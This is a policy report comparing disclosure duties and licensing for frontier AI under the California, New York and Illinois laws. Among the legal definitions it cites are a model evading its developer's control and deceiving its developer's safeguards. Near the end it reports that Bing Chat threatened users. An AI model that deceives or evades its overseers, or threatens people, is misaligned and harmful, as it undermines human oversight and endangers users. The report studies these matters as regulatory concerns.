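# Transparency duties as a first step toward licensing frontier AI

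## What disclosure duties and licenses require

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a few companies train at great expense and offer to businesses and the public. Since 2023, American lawmakers have argued over how much control the government should have over the release of these models. The mildest option is a disclosure duty, also called a transparency duty, which requires the company to publish or report certain information but doesn't let anyone block the product based on that information. The strictest is a license, also called approval gating or premarket approval, which requires the company to get the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are all closer to disclosure duties.

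Some people who expect that frontier AI will need a license think disclosure laws are the right way to begin, an approach called transparency-first sequencing. They expect lawmakers to learn from company reports what to license, and agencies to get practice judging technical claims by reading them. Others who expect licensing fear that a disclosure law, once passed, will stay unchanged for decades. Still others oppose licensing altogether. Much of their disagreement is about the forms of control between a disclosure duty and a license.

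### The rungs of control

Tern, a hypothetical company, had revenue of $800 million last year and has a new model almost ready. In Tern's own tests, the model broke into a simulated corporate network in 6 of 50 attempts. Engineers added filters to block such requests, and when they reran the tests, the model succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts. Tern's managers consider that rate acceptable, though competent people could disagree, and they plan to release the model on March 1.

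Under a disclosure duty, Tern must publish a document by March 1 describing how it tests for dangerous abilities and what the tests of this model found. It may also have to publish a safety framework, a developer's account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Tern does not have to convince anyone that one success in fifty is low enough. An official who thinks Tern has broken the law must prove that the document is missing, incomplete or false, not that the model is dangerous. Tern can release the model on March 1 even if the agency never opens the document.

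Incident reporting applies after the release. Suppose that in April a criminal gets around the filters and uses the model to break into a hospital's network. Tern must tell the agency within a fixed number of days. Tern initially decides whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident. To prove a violation, the state must later show that the event met the definition and that Tern didn't report it. If the agency receives a report and takes no action, the model stays on sale, but officials at least know about an event that Tern might otherwise have kept to itself.

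In independent verification, or third-party audit, a qualified outside body reviews the developer's safety claims. An auditor might check only that Tern followed its own framework, ran the tests it had promised and had the right people sign off. A more ambitious auditor would rerun the network test and judge whether the framework is adequate. Either way, Tern must open its files and satisfy someone outside the company, which moves part of the burden of proof onto Tern, although Tern will usually be paying the auditor. The audit goes ahead even if the regulator does nothing, because the developer has the duty to hire an auditor. A bad audit report delays the release only if the statute requires a delay.

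Stop power is the authority to suspend or restrict a model case by case, without requiring permission for every model. Tern releases its model on March 1 as planned. The agency reads the test results, worries about the one success in fifty, and orders Tern to withdraw the model or restrict it to vetted customers. The agency has to act first and bears the burden of proof, so it must give reasons that a court will accept. If it is short of staff or hasn't noticed the problem, the model stays on the market.

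A license reverses the default. Tern files an application with its test results and cannot release the model on March 1 unless the agency has approved it. Tern now has to show that one success in fifty is low enough. If the agency does nothing, Tern has to wait, unless the statute treats silence as consent after a set number of days. Lawmakers can also require a license for training. Tern would then have needed permission before it knew what the model could do, and the agency would have had to judge a plan instead of a test result.

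The same inconclusive evidence about Tern's model leaves it on sale under stop power but keeps it off the market under a license. A weak agency with stop power therefore lets dangerous models through, while a weak licensing agency delays harmless ones or approves applications it cannot properly judge. This is why arguments about licensing so often turn into arguments about state capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and access an agency needs to judge technical claims.

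### From licensing proposals to disclosure laws

The American debate began with proposals for licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license models above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Congress enacted neither. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, did not require a license but required much more than disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began, annual audits by outside assessors, and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first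 violation and 30 percent for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto statement he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and an expert working group then produced a report that emphasized whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices. In 2025 the legislature passed SB 53, which kept the requirements for published safety plans and incident reports but dropped the shutdown rule, the duties before training and the audits. Newsom signed it on September 29.

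### What state law now requires

The statutes of California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording. The same two thresholds appear in the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The statutes define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They define a "large frontier developer" as a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a basic report at release and report serious incidents, but the fines in the California and New York texts apply only to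 large developers.

The three statutes also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

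Deadlines, penalties and start dates differ by state. California's start date comes from the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), New York's from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

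| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred |
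| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
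| Highest rung | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Independent verification |

In each state a large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased models against theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must also publish a transparency report, before or when it releases a model, that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Tern could publish its report and open the model to customers at the same time, nine in the morning on March 1. A large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

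These duties go somewhat beyond disclosure, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If Tern's framework rules out releasing any model that succeeds more than once in fifty attempts on the network test, and Tern releases one that succeeds five times, the attorney general can sue. But Tern wrote that limit itself, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for frameworks. A developer that finds its limit inconvenient may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a precise one. The maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

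The duty to report incidents covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident." The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the trained parameters) that leads to death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model's use of deception against its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The hospital break-in would probably not qualify, since a human criminal directed it and the damage fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Reports to the state are exempt from public records laws. The public gets an annual summary of anonymized and aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

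New York's law was stricter when the legislature passed it. The original bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, prohibited the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard that a court could have applied after the fact without a licensing agency. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected in an accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the original article with a text modeled on California's and dropped the prohibition. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept the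 72-hour deadline and gave the new office power to write rules and to charge large developers for its running costs.

Illinois went further in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the annual audit the significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The audit requirement revives one of the provisions that California had dropped along with SB 1047. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The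 audit covers compliance, so an auditor of Tern would check whether the company ran the network test that its framework describes, but would have no duty to decide whether one success in fifty is safe.

California has since started to regulate AI auditors, though it does not yet require frontier developers to hire them. Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026, both covering AI systems in general, with no computing power or revenue threshold. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and procedures for suspending them. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the statute expressly does not require developers to undergo an audit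 in order to develop or deploy a model. Developers that choose to be audited gain a modest legal benefit, because an audit performed to the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from their model.

AB 1405 applies to audits that check a company's controls for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. Auditors may not review their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone to audit a company where they held a responsible role in the audited work during the previous 12 months. Violations can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general. The two laws do not yet require independent verification, but Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of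 Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that they are a first step toward future audit requirements.

One provision in the New York and Illinois statutes reads like a license. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file and the required payment. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes New York's version as a registration-style program and gives the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day. The statutes require the statement to list the company's names, addresses, principal owners and, in New York, three contact persons, and the agencies may require further information. But neither statute requires an agency to approve the model before release, so Tern could file, pay and release its model on March 1 with its one success in fifty.

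## The case for disclosure first and a license later

People who want disclosure now and a license later argue that rules written before anyone understands a risk tend to target the wrong thing. They also argue that nobody yet knows which measure, whether computing power, revenue or a test result, separates dangerous models from harmless ones. They say an agency that has never judged an AI developer's claims needs practice before it can sensibly grant or refuse a license. They add that legislatures will pass disclosure duties today, while most stricter bills have failed or returned in weaker form.

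Several of the people who developed these claims don't argue that a license should follow disclosure. In October 2024, weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, published a joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They disagreed about the vetoed bill, but both wanted the public to know what the leading companies were building. Their proposal includes no plan for a later license. Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare for strict regulation without committing to it, and under present conditions they oppose a licensing regime like the one for medicines. Dario Amodei comes closest to stating the whole sequence, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.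 Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would need any license that Congress created.

### Rules written too early

If Congress had created a license in 2023, it would have had to tell the new agency what to test for. Amodei recalls that Anthropic already thought future models might help someone make biological weapons or act dangerously on their own. But the company did not know what form these dangers would take, how best to test for them or how to reduce them. He argues that a law written then would have run a high risk of imposing low-value paperwork while missing the most important dangers.

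He draws on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework the company wrote for itself. When a developer fixes a list of requirements in advance, he writes, unimportant items are likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. The 95 percent figure is one executive's impression, not a measurement. But such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's own policy, because the legislature has to pass another law to correct them.

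Anthropic's proposals show how quickly a list of dangers to test for can become outdated. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed a disclosure law for the largest developers. It would have required their published frameworks to cover at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from models that act autonomously against their developers' intentions. This minimum list did not include cyberattacks. Eleven months later, Amodei treated cyberattacks as the clearest proof that the risks had arrived. A licensing agency that tested only for the dangers on the 2025 list would have missed them. Still, the California legislature included cyberattacks in its definition of catastrophic risk in the summer of 2025, so a careful drafter could have avoided the omission.

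Winter and Bullock point to an older example, the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to regulate home taping. The personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has turned out better. These two cases show that lawmakers can misjudge a technology that is already on sale, but advocates of restraint picked them, so they aren't evidence of how often early rules fail.

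Waiting for proof before regulating AI may leave society unprepared, though measures adopted early may turn out to be useless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, quotes an international assessment by 96 experts that calls this an "evidence dilemma". The report recommends laws that produce evidence, such as public reporting, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also shows how little companies were disclosing voluntarily. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, the average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for the steps taken to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models after release.

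Some critics of the demand for evidence recommend the same first step. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They treat a lack of evidence as a reason to pass a law that will produce some. They conclude that regulation should first help people identify, study and debate the risks of AI, and they list 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

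Kokotajlo and Ball wanted specific evidence, and their Foundation for American Innovation proposal has four measures for getting it. The first would require a company to tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. If Tern's engineers saw its model break into a corporate network, Tern would have to announce the capability soon afterward, though a federal institute could publish the news without naming the company. The state laws let companies wait until the day of release to tell the public. The second measure would have companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. The third would have them publish a safety case, an argument for why a model won't cause a catastrophe. Tern would have to explain why one success in fifty was tolerable, and outside scientists could attack its reasoning, but no regulator would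 have to approve it. The fourth would protect whistleblowers, using the text of SB 1047 as a starting point.

Evidence of this kind mostly comes from the companies themselves. Bommasani and colleagues report that researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. They are careful not to accuse AI developers of similar motives, but they conclude that transparency alone is insufficient and that someone independent must verify what companies claim. So lawmakers who want disclosure for the evidence it yields have good reason to require audits at the same time.

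### Where to draw the line

A license needs a threshold, because no agency could examine every AI model and few people want it to. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which Winter and Bullock think was sensible when the legislature passed the bill in the summer of 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that ranked among the best of its day. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model, though that figure understates the full cost because it excludes earlier experiments. Even so, a model near the frontier could have fallen far below California's threshold within months, and lawmakers would have needed a new bill to change it.

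Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the group's draft, singles out numerical thresholds as particularly likely to become obsolete. A threshold based on test results would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but Anthropic argued in 2025 that methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to provide for changing the metric as well as the number.

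Anthropic has changed the thresholds it proposes for these duties. In July 2025 it suggested annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, as examples of where duties might begin. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, proposed covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations if their developers had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The new revenue threshold was five times the earlier figure, and the computing threshold was a tenth of the one in the state statutes.

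Advocates of disclosure first can accept a badly placed threshold for now, because a mistake does less harm under a disclosure duty than under a licensing requirement. If the threshold is too low, a small company writes an unnecessary report, whereas a license would also delay its product. Meanwhile, the reports might show where the threshold belongs. An agency that received test results from twenty models could check whether the models that broke into networks were also the ones that took the most computing power to train.

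That check would require comparable tests, but the state statutes let each developer choose its own. Tern's fifty attempts on a simulated network are of little use for judging a competitor that ran a different test. The reports also come only from developers that already meet the legal definition. California requires no report on a model trained with 10^25 operations, however dangerous it is, so officials would have to learn from outside researchers, their own tests or an accident that the threshold is too high. Disclosure can therefore help lawmakers see that a threshold covers too many models, but it is much less likely to show them which dangerous models it misses.

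Winter and Bullock would leave the definition of a frontier model to an agency, which can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They admit this gives unelected officials power over an important industry and may raise constitutional problems. An early version of SB 1047 did leave more of the definition to regulators. Winter and Bullock think lawmakers added the $100 million figure to reassure startups that the bill would not reach them. A fixed number may therefore be one of the concessions needed to pass the law.

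### Practice for the agency

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the federal government should start building the capacity to regulate AI now. The reasoning is that AI may have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, possibly within two, and that strict regulation may be necessary if it does. The federal government will almost certainly have to do the regulating, since it has far more staff, money and expertise than any state, and nobody else can realistically take charge of national security. It cannot build the necessary competence in days or even months.

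The last step favors disclosure over a license only if an inexperienced licensing agency would do damage while it learned, since an agency that began licensing tomorrow would also be building its competence. Winter and Bullock think it would do damage, and write that an unprepared government might burden the industry without protecting the public. Recruiting scarce specialists and setting up secure ways to test models and share results takes years. They would have officials begin with reports, so that an agency learns to handle sensitive information before it has to act on it.

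Reading developers' reports teaches officials some of what a licensing agency must know. An official who sees test results from several developers every quarter will learn which tests are rigorous and which companies leave things out. But she won't learn to refuse a product, because she never has to decide whether a success rate of one in fifty is low enough to approve it, write down her reasons, and defend them in court against the developer's lawyers.

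It also matters who receives the reports. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, under which companies publish information, from reporting requirements, under which they send more sensitive information to an agency. Publication lets academics and journalists examine the companies' claims, but only reporting ensures that officials get practice doing so. Winter and Bullock think reporting belongs at the federal level because states generally lack the means to handle the information securely and use it. The state laws, however, give that practice to state officials, so if Congress later creates a federal license, the officials who have spent years reading about frontier models won't work for the agency that issues it.

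The federal government had begun to collect such reports. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and their measures for protecting model weights to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Winter and Bullock estimated that about five companies would each have to send roughly one email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. A disclosure duty that rests on an executive order can therefore end before agency staff learn much from it.

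A federal statute could fix this. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by two members of the House of Representatives, would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and let it write detailed rules for auditors. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock supports these provisions but opposes the draft as written because it would override too many state laws. Funding matters as much as legal power. In a shorter essay, Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart. A disclosure law would do little for an agency's capacity if it provided reports but no budget for specialists to read them.

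### What legislatures will pass

The argument from feasibility rests mainly on California's experience, where the governor vetoed SB 1047 and the milder SB 53 became law a year later. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Kokotajlo and Ball had predicted something like this in the Foundation for American Innovation proposal, where they called transparency "lower-downside" and more likely to win wide support than other regulation. Their agreement on transparency, despite their dispute over SB 1047, was a small piece of evidence that it could win such support.

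Disclosure laws pass easily partly because they require little that is new. Winter and Bullock observe that the state laws essentially require the kinds of documents that developers were already publishing voluntarily. Lawmakers still gain something by requiring them. Anthropic argued in 2025 that without a law, companies could withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful, just when the public would most need them. But a law that mostly preserves existing documents is unlikely to add much new evidence in its first years. A law that gave officials a lot of new information would also meet more resistance from the companies.

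Winter and Bullock also argue that readers who want a license at once should support disclosure now and keep campaigning for more, because proposals such as a treaty against frontier AI development have no realistic chance in the near future. This is good advice if passing the weaker law does not make the stronger one less likely. Illinois provides some evidence that it doesn't, because its legislature took California's text and added an annual audit less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53. Bullock writes that the three state laws were always meant as a foundation for later efforts, not as "a stable end state", but this is an advocate's account and does not bind the legislatures.

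The same essays contain a reason for doubt. Winter and Bullock warn against premature licensing because regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". A disclosure regime may also be hard to change. One of Bommasani and colleagues' eight main principles concerns early choices, and they cite the internet, whose first technical designs persisted even as their risks became apparent. If the first law tends to last, lawmakers should worry about starting with one that is too weak as well as one that is too strong.

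### Amodei declares the first stage over

Amodei describes a plan with two stages. In the first, developers would disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. In the second, once the risks were clearer, lawmakers would use that evidence to write a law aimed precisely at the worst of them. Anthropic supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois on this basis. Amodei acknowledges that politics also played a part. He writes that such measures were not enough but "felt like all that was possible" while most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology.

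By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It could use this power only for those four dangers, with safeguards against political favoritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

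Amodei's proposal is the clearest statement of the sequence, but it leaves open whether the sequence ends in a license. He never calls the government's power over releases a license, though he compares it to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before passengers can fly on it. The power he lists, to block or deter a release in light of an outside assessment, is closer to stop power than to a license. He does not say whether Tern, on March 1, would have to wait for a decision or could go ahead unless the government objected. Anthropic's accompanying framework also lets lawmakers begin with lighter enforcement.

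The first stage was very short. When the essay appeared, California's law had been in force for about five months, New York's had not taken effect, and California's first public summary of incident reports was still more than six months away. Amodei's main evidence is the ability of Anthropic's own Mythos model to find flaws in software, and he does not credit any report filed under a disclosure law. He may well be right that the evidence is now sufficient. But if it came from a company that studied its own model and chose to announce what it found, the essay does little to show whether mandatory disclosure produces evidence that lawmakers would otherwise lack.

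A plan that legislates in stages has to fit two or more rounds of lawmaking into the time available. Amodei fears that the measures policymakers are now considering are at least a year behind the technology. Bommasani and colleagues point out that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 but the federal government did not require belts in new cars until 1968, and they say society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

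Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments may then need stricter measures than he now proposes. He would again wait before designing them, because he thinks it would be as hard to do now as designing his current proposals would have been in 2024. The reasoning is consistent, but the approach depends on lawmakers noticing each new stage in time.

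### A two-period example

A numerical example shows how much this sequence depends on lawmakers acting in time. Its figures are invented for this report and are not estimates from any of the work cited. Suppose there are two periods of a few years each, and a 0.2 chance that frontier AI poses a high risk. If it does, the harm without a license is 200 in each period. Otherwise there is no harm. A license removes the harm completely but imposes a burden of 30 per period, counting paperwork, delay and the benefits lost when models come late or never. A disclosure duty imposes a burden of 2 in the first period and prevents no harm by itself.

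Without any license, the expected harm is 0.2 × 200 = 40 per period, or 80 over both periods. Licensing throughout costs 60. If disclosure comes first, society pays 2 for the reports and bears the expected harm of 40 in the first period. Let q be the chance that disclosure reveals a high risk when there is one, and t the chance that lawmakers then enact a license for the second period. When both happen, society pays 30 for the license instead of suffering a harm of 200, which saves 170. The risk is high with probability 0.2, so the expected saving is 0.2 × 170 × qt = 34qt.

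| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No license | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| License throughout | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Disclosure first | 42 | 40 − 34qt | 82 − 34qt |
| License first, repealed with chance r if unneeded | 30 | 30 − 24r | 60 − 24r |

Disclosure first has a lower total cost than no license when qt is above about 0.06, a low threshold. To have a lower total cost than licensing throughout, it needs qt above about 0.65. Good reports aren't enough to reach that level if the legislature is slow. For example, if disclosure reveals nine in ten high risks and lawmakers act on seven in ten of those they learn about, qt is 0.63 and the total cost is 60.6, slightly higher than under licensing throughout.

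The result depends heavily on some assumptions that advocates of disclosure first would question. They might argue that a new agency would license badly. If its license removed only half the harm in the first period, licensing throughout would cost 80, and disclosure first would cost less whenever qt exceeded about 0.06. This assumes that reading reports would prepare the agency for the second period just as well as granting licenses would. They might also argue that early models were not yet dangerous. With no harm in the first period, disclosure first costs 42 − 34qt, which is always less than 60. But lawmakers could instead schedule a license to begin in the second period, at a cost of 30, and disclosure first costs less than that only when qt exceeds about 0.35.

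A higher chance of danger, by contrast, weakens the case for disclosure first. Under the original assumptions, once the chance of high risk passes about 0.25, disclosure first does worse than licensing throughout even if q and t are both 1, because the harm in the first period is too large to make up later. This is one way to understand Amodei's change of position. Someone who supported disclosure in 2025 could support binding controls in 2026 without giving up the earlier argument, because the danger now looked more likely.

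The last row of the table allows for repeal. If the risk turns out to be low, which happens four times in five, lawmakers may abolish the license after one period and save 30. If they do so with probability r, licensing first costs 60 − 24r. At r = 0.25, disclosure first costs less only if qt is above about 0.82. At r = 0.5, licensing first costs 48, and disclosure first can at best match that, if it always detects a high risk and lawmakers always act. Disclosure first is therefore better only if lawmakers promptly add a license when the evidence supports one but seldom repeal a license that turns out to be unnecessary.

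## The case that disclosure will become the end state

People who expect a disclosure law to last for decades think both probabilities in the two-period example are low. They expect that company reports will seldom reveal a high risk, and that lawmakers who have passed a disclosure law will seldom go on to require licenses. Some make the stronger claim that the disclosure law itself makes licensing less likely.

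The example assumed that without a disclosure law there would never be a license. But lawmakers might learn of a danger from an accident or from outside researchers, and license models anyway. Let s be the chance that they do this in time for the second period if the risk is high. Having no law in the first period then costs 80 − 34s in total, and disclosure first costs less only if qt exceeds s by about 0.06. If s is 0.3, qt must exceed about 0.36, so a disclosure law that led to a license in one high-risk case out of four would be worse than no law. To prove that disclosure is worse than no law, critics have to show that it gets in the way of stronger rules, not just that it is weak.

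People who expect disclosure to become the end state have described five mechanisms, each leading to a different prediction. Lawmakers may think they have solved the problem, companies may defend a rule they have adapted to, Congress may override stricter state laws, the reports may contain too little evidence, and the technology may advance before a second law arrives.

### Lawmakers move on

A legislature has limited time, and members who have just passed a law on frontier AI may feel they have dealt with the subject. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay on SB 53, raises this worry, remarking that such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight".

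If this mechanism is at work, committee hearings and stricter bills should become rarer after a disclosure law passes. Voters might also lose interest, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments.

So far lawmakers have mostly sought more than disclosure. Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Illinois added an audit requirement within a year. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey the law firm Crowell & Moring published after the November midterms, lists many stricter federal proposals. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and has since won a seat in Congress, now proposes independently verified safety standards with fines for violating them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, has 11 co-sponsors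 from both parties. It would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

These are still proposals, and lawmakers may lose interest in a year with fewer alarming incidents than 2026. But SB 53 did not end the discussion in its first year.

### Companies defend the rule they know

Once a disclosure law is in force, companies hire staff to comply with it and learn how much they need to say. A stricter law would make them start again, and they can argue against it by telling lawmakers that the government already regulates them. They might also prefer the existing law because, as *California's Disclosure Gambit* explains, disclosure costs money and takes up executives' time but does not threaten a company's business as a ban on releasing a model would.

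*The Policy Dystopia Model*, an analysis of the tobacco industry's political activity, describes how companies can act on such preferences. They prefer to defeat a proposal. In Uzbekistan in 1994, for example, British American Tobacco got a voluntary advertising code in place of planned legislation. If they cannot defeat a proposal, they try to delay or weaken it. They also try to make future laws harder to introduce and pass, which the analysis calls "foreclosing the legislative space".

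If this mechanism holds, stricter bills will keep appearing, and companies will defeat or dilute them by pointing to the law they already follow. The closest example is New York, where Governor Hochul's amendment dropped the release ban in the state's original bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation had cited that ban as the kind of protection SB 53 lacked. SB 53 gave Hochul a weaker alternative that the same companies already had to follow. But she had also found the original bill too vague, and might have weakened it even if California had not passed SB 53.

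Anthropic has so far done the opposite of what the mechanism predicts. It supported the state disclosure laws and then asked for binding controls. But its chief executive says he never thought disclosure was enough, so Anthropic may be a poor guide to how other developers will behave.

### A federal law overrides the states

Preemption could keep a disclosure law in place even if lawmakers stayed interested and companies stopped lobbying. Suppose Congress adopted SB 53's text in 2027 as a federal ceiling. Tern would still publish its framework and transparency reports, but Illinois could no longer make it hire an auditor in 2028. Congress did something similar in securities law when it barred states from applying merit review to many offerings.

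Americans for Responsible Innovation focuses on this danger. It calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework", partly because Congress revises laws much more slowly than California does. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to its key definitions annually. Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree that it needs changing. If Congress adopted SB 53's text, provisions that California could fix the next year might remain in federal law long after they stopped fitting the technology.

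The group would accept a federal law that avoided this. An agency would need the power to change which models and developers the law covers and what they must report. It should also be able to set minimum safety standards and respond to an emergency. So the group objects to a federal ceiling with fixed contents. A federal floor would let Illinois keep its audit requirement.

This is the easiest of the five predictions to check in advance, because anyone can read a bill's preemption clause before Congress votes on it.

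### The reports contain too little

The plan to start with transparency depends on reports that can persuade legislators to go further, and under SB 53 the companies write those reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a developer could declare, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If Tern discovered a severe danger in a model already on sale, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that danger unless it had promised to in its own framework. The state also has no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

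Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* attempts to measure these weaknesses by comparing SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI. It finds partial agreement on three, vague agreement on five and none on two. Even on transparency the law gets only a partial rating, because nobody has to check that readers understand what companies publish. The analysis concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". A law limited to disclosure was bound to fail such a demanding framework, so the ratings show how far SB 53 is from one view of good regulation, not how much officials will learn from it.

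Casper and colleagues offer better reasons to expect thin reports. After Microsoft released its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, it sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, though other researchers could have learned from one. Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may help an opposing lawyer win a case. A company that follows this advice will have less to disclose, because its employees will write less down.

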